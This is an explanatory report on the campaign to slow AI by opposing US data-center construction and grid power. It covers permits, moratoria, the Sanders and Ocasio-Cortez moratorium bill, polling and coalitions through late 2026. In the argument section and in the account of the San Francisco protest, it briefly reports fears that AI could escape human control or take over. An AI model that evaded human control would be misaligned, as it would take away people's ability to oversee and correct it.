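# Opposing data-center power buildout as a strategy for slowing AI development

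## How a data center gets its power and who can refuse it

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. AI companies need more and larger data centers every year, and each one requires land, electricity and many permits. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want to slow its development by opposing data centers and the power supply behind them. They often work alongside people with different complaints, including neighbors worried about noise, climate campaigners, and ratepayers (the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated electricity prices). Whether the strategy can work depends a good deal on procedure, such as which official signs each permit and the legal grounds for refusing it.

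### What the electricity is for

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialized chips, that AI companies use to train and run their models. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers, often for months. Deployment, which means running the finished model for users, also takes a lot of power. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, points out that serving millions of people requires huge computing capacity long after training ends. The same building can often be used for either, so opponents who block a building can't choose whether the company gives up training or deployment.

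Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors, needs large amounts of electricity in one place. In a big training run, many thousands of chips work on a single task and constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they sit close together on fast cables. Companies can split a run between distant sites, but this takes extra engineering effort and expensive links. Deployment is easier to spread across sites because answering one user takes only a small group of chips.

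Engineers measure the size of a data center by the power it can draw. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power plant. Scott puts the average American data center in 2025 at 40 MW. A hyperscale data center, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies favor, might draw 100 MW, which over a year is as much electricity as about 81,000 homes use. Frontier AI campuses are much larger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, lists two under construction in Texas: Stargate Frontier, at 1,820 MW, and Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400 MW site meant mostly for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. At full load, Nexus Hubbard would use as much electricity as five million homes.

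A data-center campus can get that much power in two ways. The usual one is interconnection, the approval and physical work (substations, lines, transformers) needed to attach a large user to the public grid. The other is behind-the-meter power, which the campus generates and uses on its own site without passing it through the grid. Some campuses combine them. On-site generation avoids the wait for the grid, but gas turbines still need air permits.

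### From land option to operation

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW campus on farmland at the edge of an American county. At full capacity, it would use about as much electricity as 400,000 homes. That size is realistic; Scott describes a $10 billion campus just as large by the developer Compass in Meridian, Mississippi. The steps below are in a typical order, but states differ and several steps usually overlap.

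The developer first pays the landowner for an option, which is the right to buy the land later at an agreed price. If the approvals fail, the developer loses little more than the option fee. Most of this happens out of public view. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026), a study of when local resistance succeeds, describes confidential site selection and private talks about infrastructure and tax incentives, some of which produce commitments before residents have heard of a project. Officials may not recognize a data center proposal either. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) repeats the warning signs that Cuyahoga County, Ohio, published for its towns, including a shell company as applicant, a very large parcel, and a vague description such as "technology park".

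At this stage, only the landowner can refuse a project outright. State and local governments can withhold tax breaks, which makes a project more expensive but doesn't forbid it. These breaks are often large; Mississippi, for example, is exempting the Meridian campus from state income and franchise taxes for ten years.

Farmland is rarely zoned for a data center campus, so the developer next asks the city council or county commission for a rezoning or a special use permit. Local government has the most power at this step. Under zoning authority delegated by the state, it can decide how land is used in the interest of public health, safety and welfare. It can refuse the request or approve it with conditions on noise, water or distance from houses.

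Voters can also oppose data centers through ballot measures and recalls where state or local law allows them. In November 2026, Edgewater, Florida, voted to add a data center ban to its city charter. Stanciuc recounts that in Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 GW, residents recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it.

States can take this local power back, and it weakens once a developer has permits. West Virginia has passed a law that blocks local ordinances limiting "high impact" data center projects. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* describes this example as notable because few states have gone so far. Miklian notes that permits give a developer rights under the rules in force on the day of issue. If the angriest residents come to the council after that day, it is mostly left to argue about terms.

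Meanwhile, the developer negotiates with the local utility. To serve 500 MW, the utility may have to build a substation and new lines, and perhaps buy or build generation, so the contract has to settle who pays and what the developer owes if it uses less power than it promised or leaves early. The state's public utility commission regulates retail prices and, Scott explains, approves large connections and the upgrades they require. It can reject an arrangement that shifts the cost of the campus onto other customers. In practice, this more often leads to a change in price than a refusal of service, since utilities traditionally have a duty to serve customers in their territory. Recent laws also address price. Utah lets utilities sign separate contracts with data centers so that other customers don't pay for the upgrades, and Oregon has told its commission to create a special rate for data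 centers.

The contract is of little use until engineers have studied the connection. In much of the country, the study involves a grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, such as the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Engineers model what would happen if another 500 MW of demand were added during the hour of the year when the grid is most strained, and which power lines or plants would have to be expanded first. They can legally delay the connection on reliability grounds until the upgrades are built, which can take years for a campus this large.

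Queues for grid connection also delay data centers, even when opponents do nothing. New York's grid operator had nearly 12 GW of data center requests waiting in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). In Texas, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts the requests before ERCOT, the grid operator, at over 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand. Data centers make up about nine-tenths of the new requests. That figure is not a forecast, because developers commonly file for more sites than they intend to build. In June 2026, a 300 MW proposal in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, was on hold because of a backlog at the grid operator, as the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reported. The developer called the delay temporary.

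Once connected, a data center also has duties to the grid. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information about their projects and follow rules for cutting their power use when the grid runs short. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) treats that law as the foundation for the state's later, tougher oversight.

A data center also needs state environmental permits. Even a campus that takes all its power from the grid keeps generators for outages. A 635 MW proposal near Massena, New York, includes 316 diesel units, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The state environmental agency regulates their emissions under the federal Clean Air Act. It may also regulate water withdrawals for cooling and the discharge of wastewater and stormwater. Many states also require an environmental review of the whole project. The agency can refuse a project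 that would break the emission or water standards, but it generally has no authority to refuse one because the public dislikes it or because of what its computers will do. Opponents who lose at the agency can go to court, which takes time regardless of the outcome.

The governor doesn't vote on our campus, but the agencies answer to the governor to varying degrees. In 2026 the governors of New York and Texas both showed that an order to those agencies can halt a whole class of applications at once. A governor can also veto a moratorium. In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide one, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project already under way at a former paper mill.

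Construction needs its own local permits, from a land disturbance permit before work starts to a certificate of occupancy at the end. Local governments can legally use these to hold up a project. When DeKalb County, Georgia, paused data center applications for 100 days in 2025, the pause covered all of these permits and even business licenses, but it exempted existing data centers. By this stage, though, the developer has bought the land and holds most of its approvals, so a refusal is much more likely to end in a lawsuit. The campus usually starts up in phases, as buildings and grid upgrades are finished.

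No federal statute governs where data centers go. Scott describes federal regulation as indirect, operating through grid reliability standards, the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, and environmental review where a project uses federal land or money. Congress could probably use its power over interstate commerce either to impose a national halt or to override states and counties that refuse data centers.

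### Four instruments

People who talk about "blocking data centers" may mean any of four things, and they differ in what they stop.

The smallest form of refusal is to block one project. A council that denies a rezoning keeps the campus off that land but leaves the electricity available to other customers, and the developer can take its plans to another county. A refusal by the grid operator or the utility commission does restrict power, but only at that site and on the terms proposed.

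A local moratorium is a temporary legal halt on new permits, applications or construction across a town or county. It is purely a land-use instrument, and its legal basis varies by state. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have statutes that expressly allow moratoria. Courts in Louisiana and the attorney general in New York have found the authority in the general police power, which is the power to protect public health and welfare. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has held that the power to zone doesn't include the power to suspend zoning. Where the authority exists, according to Columbia Law School, the local government normally has to find that it needs time to study the matter or revise its rules, and has to set an end date, often within a year. Harvey County, Kansas, has a longer pause, which runs to the end of 2028. A developer can also claim that a pause takes its property without compensation.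 Judges have weighed such claims case by case since a 2002 U.S. Supreme Court decision, and a short pause that spares existing applications is fairly safe.

The obvious weakness of a county moratorium is that it applies only within the county. *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, a recommendation from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concedes that a local pause may push development into an adjacent area with weaker protections, where it would still affect electricity bills across the whole utility region.

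A statewide pause closes that exit within the state, but its effect depends heavily on what the state pauses. New York's order pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more and leaves local permits alone. Texas paused interconnection, which directly limits access to grid power, and later paused environmental permits too. A developer that cannot get a grid connection may try to generate power on site, which is hard without an air permit. A developer that lacks only the air permit may keep its place in the interconnection queue and wait. Proposals in other states vary as much. A Michigan bill would have barred both the state's utility regulator and local governments from approving data centers, so it would have affected access to both power and land. Size thresholds in these bills range from 1 MW in Virginia to 100 MW in Oklahoma, all far below the size of a frontier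 campus.

A national ban would need an act of Congress. The bill before Congress would stop data-center construction rather than restrict electricity, but that distinction would matter much less once developers had no other state to move to, though they could still build in other countries.

### Timeline

- **December 2025.** Environmental groups called for a national moratorium on new data centers until regulations are in place. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* counts more than two hundred groups behind the demand.
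- **March 2026.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal bill to halt construction until Congress passes AI safeguards.
- **July 14, 2026.** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide pause. She has described it as lasting about a year, but the order sets no deadline, as Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) observes.
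- **August 3, 2026.** Governor Greg Abbott of Texas halted data center interconnections pending an audit. ERCOT aimed to finish by December, Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, reported.
- **September 21, 2026.** Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving data center permits as well.
- **November 3, 2026.** Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In Texas, Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium.
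- **November 17, 2026.** Foxhall (2026), in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, reported that the Texas regulator had gone back to work on the permits.

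## The case for blocking data centers to slow AI

Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national halt to data center construction in December 2025. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) described him as probably the first member of Congress to do so. He said AI was growing without regulation, and he feared its effects on jobs and children's development. Towns and counties had already begun pausing data centers for more local reasons. Tech Policy Press' *The real race for an AI moratorium*, published the same week, found such pauses in at least fourteen states and compared them to pulling an emergency brake.

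### The argument

People who want to block data centers because of AI risk reason roughly as follows.

1. Frontier AI could end in catastrophe, and nobody can yet rule that out. In his February 2026 statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, Sanders cited experts who fear that AI could soon become smarter than humans and escape their control. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent.
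2. Progress at the frontier depends on compute. Bigger models need more chips, and so do the experiments that researchers run to find better methods.
3. Compute needs buildings and electricity, which are much easier to control than software. Outsiders can't see a new training method. A gigawatt campus is visible from the road, takes years to build, and needs approval from officials who answer to voters.
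4. If the public refuses the buildings and the power, frontier AI slows down, even if the companies and the White House never agree to it.
5. A slower pace is worth having. Legislators and safety researchers could use the extra time, and companies that want to build again would have a reason to accept rules they now resist.

According to this argument, even a temporary halt would be worthwhile. Some defenders expect that somebody will eventually build AI that replaces human labor, but they still value the extra time before that happens.

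The plan could fail even if frontier AI is as dangerous as its defenders think. Premise 2 is only partly true, since companies also learn to do more with the chips they have. Defenders reply that this learning requires compute. One guess, from an online discussion of Sanders's plan among people worried about AI risk, was that about half of this learning depends on hardware growth. Premise 4 is weaker, because a developer may build a rejected campus somewhere else.

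An earlier, more tentative version of the idea appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk. A commenter asked what advocates of slower AI could learn from the NIMBY ("not in my backyard") movement, in which residents use planning rules to keep new building out of their neighborhoods. Someone replied that this was rather silly, because building restrictions push out the poorest tenants first and AI companies would just pay more. They compared the plan to using zoning to make Elon Musk homeless. They added that the companies could convert almost any large building or go elsewhere, since location matters less to a data center than to a household.

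Some of these objections have weakened over time. Offering more money doesn't help a developer in a county that has stopped taking applications, and a campus that draws as much power as a city can't move into an empty warehouse. The objection that developers will build elsewhere is still serious, and it is the main reason to prefer a national halt to a local one.

### The federal bill

Local officials generally have to refuse a data center on grounds such as land use or pollution, but Congress could block data centers explicitly over concerns about AI. Sanders introduced a bill to do this, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on March 25, 2026.

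The findings, which come next, explain why Congress is acting and have no legal force of their own. Six of their ten warnings are about jobs, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The findings also include Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction. Only one warning is about electricity, and it concerns the data center that Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, is building in Louisiana.

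A second list quotes people who have called for regulation or a pause. It includes the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and a statement in which Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. These passages are about developing AI, and none mentions data centers. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported slowing down only on the condition that other countries do the same.

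Under the bill, a site counts as an "artificial intelligence data center" if anyone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its purpose, if it can draw more than 20 MW and has either liquid cooling or racks (the cabinets that hold servers) designed to receive at least 20 kilowatts each. The 20 MW threshold is half the size of the average American data center in 2025. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, an essay critical of the bill, points out that business and cloud data centers have these features too, so the halt would catch a good deal of computing that has little to do with frontier AI. But the breadth makes evasion harder, because a company that split a campus into many 15 MW sites would still fall under the first test if it used them for AI at scale.

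From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading of these sites could not "commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means that work already under way would have to stop, even if permits had been issued. This would halt construction of the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas. The bill contains no exemptions, even for hospitals or the military.

Existing data centers could keep training models and serving users, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill defines a data center to include its equipment and server racks, so replacing a hall of old chips with newer ones would probably count as an upgrade. It is unclear whether a company could replace a failed server with an identical one. On a strict reading, American AI companies would have to work with roughly the compute installed on the day of enactment, and somewhat less each year as hardware wore out. The ban on upgrades matters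 for slowing AI because new chips do much more work per watt than old ones. If the bill banned only new buildings, companies could keep adding compute by putting new chips in the buildings they had.

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that did all of the following:

- The federal government would review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
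- Workers would share in the economic gains from AI, through policies to prevent job displacement and to spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centers would not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change, and would receive no subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

Even then, the halt would continue unless one of the new laws expressly ended it.

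Only the first condition deals with extinction risk, and it applies to products before release. A company can train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without releasing it, and the conditions would not require the government to examine it during that time. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law even if the conditions had not been met. The bill's larger effect would be to make companies wait for Congress to act before building, whereas now they may build if Congress does nothing.

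The final section would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for large-scale AI use to any country without laws comparable to those conditions. The United States has not passed such laws, and few if any other countries would qualify, so the ban would probably cover allies as well as rivals at first. Sanders's office presents the ban as a way to stop a global race in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), but it is disputed whether the ban would keep builders from moving abroad. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), describes the required foreign laws as protecting humanity from "existential risks", a phrase that doesn't appear in the bill.

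The bill sets no fines, but it would let the Secretary of Energy enforce its rules by issuing subpoenas, inspecting sites and making future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data center's energy, water, noise, wages and financing.

### Support in Congress

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on June 24, 2026. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors. The House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), keeps the Senate version's wording about the future of humanity, but her office replaced it with "long-term economic and social stability" in its summary. In her own statement, she still referred to the "existential harm" that AI poses to society.

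Neither bill has made much progress. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report from the day of the Senate introduction, described the legislation as unlikely to advance in either chamber. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) shows the Senate bill going to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, with no later action. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

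They will do so in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House members held a press conference to urge passage. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) lists Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department, among them. Pingree cited energy prices, strain on the grid, pollution and health.

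The most important supporter of a national halt may be Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the bill. He called for a moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced hers, though he was not one of her original cosponsors. His office's *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives his condition for lifting it, a way to ensure that data centers "don't harm our nation's air, water, and power bills". Meeting that condition would not require any rules about the safety of AI models.

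Some Republicans have also supported moratoriums. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* notes that Representative Nancy Mace supported one in her state, South Carolina. In November, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal one. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guarantees "no rate increases", according to a Washington Examiner report reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. In an interview for Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), economist Matt Hasan warned against assuming that everyone who wants accountability from data centers wants to stop building them.

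### Three ways a halt might help

Supporters differ on what a halt is for. The simplest aim is direct delay, since fewer data centers mean less compute and therefore slower progress. Sanders's office takes this view, describing the bill as slowing AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Some AI-risk advocates share it. A reader of Asterisk responded to the essay *Pausing isn't policy* by saying that the bill, with its export controls, was "the closest thing to a pause anyone in office is offering". The essay's author accepted that description and agreed that the bill would slow AI at least marginally if it could pass, but still thought it a poor use of American leverage over chips.

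A halt on new data centers would delay AI less the later it comes, because it stops companies from adding chips but leaves the existing ones running. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay by a writer who shares the worry about AI, argues that companies would spend their money on better research using existing compute, and that a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only months.

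Other supporters see the halt mainly as leverage for legislation. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) says a moratorium "isn't the end goal" but a way to force democratic control over AI. Pallone seems to think similarly. In an interview a month after his endorsement, he described plans to pursue federal guardrails first and keep the moratorium as a threat (E&E News, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). The threat may have some effect even if the bill never passes. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, did not endorse the bill but warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the White House was taking a risk by relying on limited rules, because "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

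Whoever holds the leverage over data centers decides what to trade it for. Suppose that in 2027 the industry offers to pay for all its own power plants and grid upgrades, and to meet strict pollution limits, if Congress stops pursuing a halt. Hawley would get what he asked for, and Pallone would get most of what he wanted. AI-risk advocates who had helped them would have delayed AI by a few months at most and gained no control over frontier AI. To avoid that, advocates need allies in Congress who would refuse such an offer unless it included AI safety rules. Sanders's bill at least includes those rules among its conditions.

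A third hope is that the campaign will build a mass movement, whether or not any halt becomes law. Another Asterisk reader defended the bill on these grounds, arguing that people worried about jobs or the environment would hear about the wider risks of AI from someone who also took their concerns seriously. The coalition would resemble the movement for more housing, which brings together developers, young renters and some socialists who otherwise dislike one another. There are early signs of new groups joining. The American Association of University Professors has endorsed the bill, following a national nurses' union, and describes its aim as ensuring "the safety of local communities and humanity".

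This appeals to AI-risk advocates because they have few supporters of their own. PauseAI, an international campaign group separate from PauseAI US, operates in more than 15 countries but raised only about $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026, and its largest protest drew 300 people. By comparison, more than 200 organizations backed the December 2025 call for a national data center moratorium. PauseAI's organizers believe that politicians who already accept the danger will not act until voters press them to. A member of the European Parliament told them the same thing at a conference in Brussels.

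PauseAI demands a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty, but it treats the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would give it up for a better one. Its organizers also acknowledge that a mass movement could drift from its purpose or turn against AI in general. This risk is greater in a campaign against data centers, because many recruits joined over their electricity bills and may leave once the bills come down.

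## The climate, ratepayer and community case, and the alliance with AI-risk advocates

Most people who oppose a data center near them are worried about their electricity bill, a new gas plant or the loss of farmland, and aren't trying to slow AI research. A developer could in principle address any of these concerns and still build. How far AI-risk advocates can rely on these opponents depends on what concessions the opponents would accept.

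### What the other opponents want

Ratepayer groups are concerned with who pays for wires and power plants. A utility normally recovers the cost of new equipment from all its customers over decades, so households make up the difference if a data center pays less than its equipment cost or closes early. Utilities sometimes pass on such costs, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, wants construction to stop while legislators write new rules. Its director, Kerwin Olson, blames both technology companies and "monopoly utilities" in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Such groups would have few objections left if data centers paid for everything that utilities built to serve them, under contracts long enough to cover the cost.

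Some of the figures in this argument are wrong or misleading. Truthout's *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow* reports that electricity prices rose 250 percent in five years where data centers cluster. A similar, widely repeated figure is 267 percent. Andy Masley, a blogger who fears advanced AI but defends data centers against environmental criticism, traces it to the wholesale price at one point on the New York grid, near a nuclear plant that had recently closed, and not to household bills.

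Climate campaigners object mainly to new gas generation, because a gas plant that opens for a data center in 2028 could still be running in the 2050s. Some would accept data centers that run on clean power. America Is All In's *Americans receptive to local data centers powered by clean energy* urges officials to push for wind and solar instead of fossil fuels. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that leads the national campaign, is harder to satisfy. Its organizing director, Emily Wurth, wants time to consider "not how, but if this industry can operate in a responsible, sustainable manner".

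Residents have the most varied complaints. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. Over a hundred spoke against it, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. Almost two-thirds of the speakers brought up water. Understanding AI argues that this worry is exaggerated, because data centers use little water compared with farms or factories. But some objections had nothing to do with water. One speaker said the project would destroy the township's rural character. The township paused data center development for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

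Residents elsewhere complain about noise and about how few permanent jobs such a large building brings. Secrecy makes all of this worse. Jim Walsh, Food & Water Watch's policy director, told Truthout that nondisclosure agreements often keep the public from learning how much power and water a project would use, or what subsidies it would get.

Many residents would be content if the project went somewhere else, and others might accept a deal. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, offers its local branches a guide to community benefit agreements, in which a developer promises a neighborhood things like jobs or pollution controls. In June 2026, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (National Security Institute, University of Virginia, 2026) asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent would accept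 only payments above $1 million.

Other opponents care most about who makes the decision. The AI Now Institute wants a time-limited federal halt during which states, local governments and utility commissions can write their own rules, and wants any federal law to leave stricter local rules in force. Indigenous groups have asked for a three-year moratorium on tribal lands. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the dispute as one about whether elected institutions or a few executives will control AI. Someone who holds this view could accept even a very large data center if an informed community had voted for it.

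### From local fights to a national campaign

More than 230 groups made the December 2025 call for a national moratorium in a letter to Congress. The letter, Food & Water Watch's *National Data Center Moratorium Now!* (2025), lists among its signers Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth and many small local groups that had earlier fought pipelines, fracking or nuclear plants. About fifty of the groups were from New York, which adopted its pause seven months later.

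No AI-risk organization signed the letter. It mentions AI's effects on society, including lost jobs and the concentration of economic power, and cites the forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs that Sanders later used in his bill, but it does not mention AI escaping human control.

By June 2026, more than 520 organizations had signed a second letter, which called for a halt to hyperscale data centers specifically. The same day, Food & Water Watch and its partners launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition to share information and help local campaigns. Its coordinating committee includes Citizens Action Coalition, the environmental group GreenLatinos, the climate group Third Act, and Our Revolution, which grew out of Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026) credits members with helping stop at least a dozen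 projects in Indiana and pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina.

After its first big success, Governor Hochul's pause on state permits in New York, the coalition kept asking her to sign the legislature's moratorium bill. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch told Common Dreams that the coalition still wanted the bill because it was a bit stronger than her order.

### Why people object

National polls differ on how many Americans oppose a local data center, partly because their questions differ. The polling firm Gallup asked about "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026), and the National Security Institute used nearly the same words. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and a quarter did (*Opposition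 to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). An August poll by Heatmap, an energy news outlet, found the most opposition (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). The most recent poll is from Rasmussen Reports (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

| Poll | When (2026) | Who answered | Oppose one nearby |
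|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, from Jones | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 71% |
| National Security Institute | June | over 3,200 adults | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% |
| Heatmap, from NationofChange | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% |
| Rasmussen Reports | published November 23 | voters | 57% |

Opposition has grown quickly. Heatmap's figure was 33 points lower a year earlier. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, of 10,548 adults. Between January and August, the share calling data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent, and the share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent.

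Some observers think the backlash is really about AI. "What they oppose is AI," an analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, told Fortune (2026). RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners also linked opposition to unease about AI and the influence of big technology companies.

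When Gallup asked 2,054 members of its regular panel in April 2026 to explain their position in their own words, most opponents of data centers didn't mention AI. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 14 percent had negative views of AI in general. Another 13 percent had specific worries about AI, such as misuse or privacy, and 12 percent mentioned jobs, including the fear that AI will replace workers, according to Zeale. Because people could give several reasons, Masley puts the share who named AI between 14 and 27 percent. That range leaves out the people who mentioned jobs, some of whom were surely thinking of AI too.

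Survey questions with a fixed list of answers can hide concern about AI entirely. Issues & Insights (2026) asked which impact of a large data center nearby would concern people most, and 37 percent chose higher electricity costs and 21 percent demand on the grid. Someone who chose electricity costs may also dislike AI. The National Security Institute asked people to rate five possible influences on their view, including AI development, and nearly 80 percent of opponents said all five had played some part. But it is easy to agree that a listed item mattered, so this result is weak evidence of whether AI would lead anyone to attend a council meeting.

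The Annenberg survey provides better evidence on this because it covered both subjects twice. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42 percent, then 39 percent). Frequent AI users were much more hopeful about AI than people who never used it, but they opposed local data centers almost as often. So a change in views about AI probably didn't cause the rise. But people who already disliked AI may have learned about data centers in those months and begun to oppose local ones.

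Two university projects have compared data centers with other unpopular buildings, and they disagree about whether people judge data centers differently. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports a randomized experiment that also covered warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It found signs that people weigh the costs and benefits of those facilities but judge a data center as a stand-in for the AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a survey for Harvard's Salata Institute, concluded that Americans judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. The best predictor of support in his survey was whether people thought a data center would make their community a better place to live.

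AI-risk advocates most want to know whether AI safety rules would change these people's minds. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) suggests they would. In its poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57 percent opposed a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent opposed the same one with safety guardrails. However, the institute campaigns for such rules, and voters may have liked the promise of protection more than its content. A month later, *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also lobbies for AI safeguards, found that 73 percent of voters supported a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that covered local input, costs and transparency but not AI safety. Only 24 percent wanted to stop a project outright when given an alternative.

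Dislike of AI probably makes many people less willing to give a data center the benefit of the doubt, but the polls show little sign of a large group that opposes data centers because it fears a catastrophe.

### The alliance in practice

On March 21, 2026, about 200 people joined "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco, which Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Most of the protesters its reporter spoke to feared that AI would take over the world and kill people. The organizers were pleased that "we have Bernie on our side." Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill four days after the protest.

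The protesters, however, wanted AI companies to agree to pause if all their competitors did, which is not what the bill proposed. The head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, said he had chosen a demand that company leaders and employees could support, and that his main audience was Anthropic's staff. By contrast, the planning meeting in Howell Township drew at least as many people as the protest without a national campaign behind it.

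A march in London three weeks earlier had shown how awkward a joint event could be. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could wipe out humanity, came away disappointed. He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood generically hostile to big technology companies, a cause he didn't want to support. He still thought groups with deep disagreements should work together where they could, but he didn't feel the other side had been cooperating with him. This is only one person's account, and PauseAI's partners may have had complaints too.

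In American elections, the two camps have sometimes backed opposing candidates. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee, who was supported by a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend without limit) led by Brad Carson of Public First Action. Foushee narrowly won in March. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, once Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff. Wiener, a state senator, had introduced SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. These contests make it harder for the camps to trust each other, though they may reflect divisions within the Democratic Party more than disagreement over data centers, since the candidates also differ on many other issues.

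The deeper disagreement is about how capable AI is. AI-risk advocates think it is dangerous because it is powerful and improving quickly. Many critics on the left think companies exaggerate its abilities, and some see talk of extinction as part of the companies' marketing. Brian Merchant, who writes about AI and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

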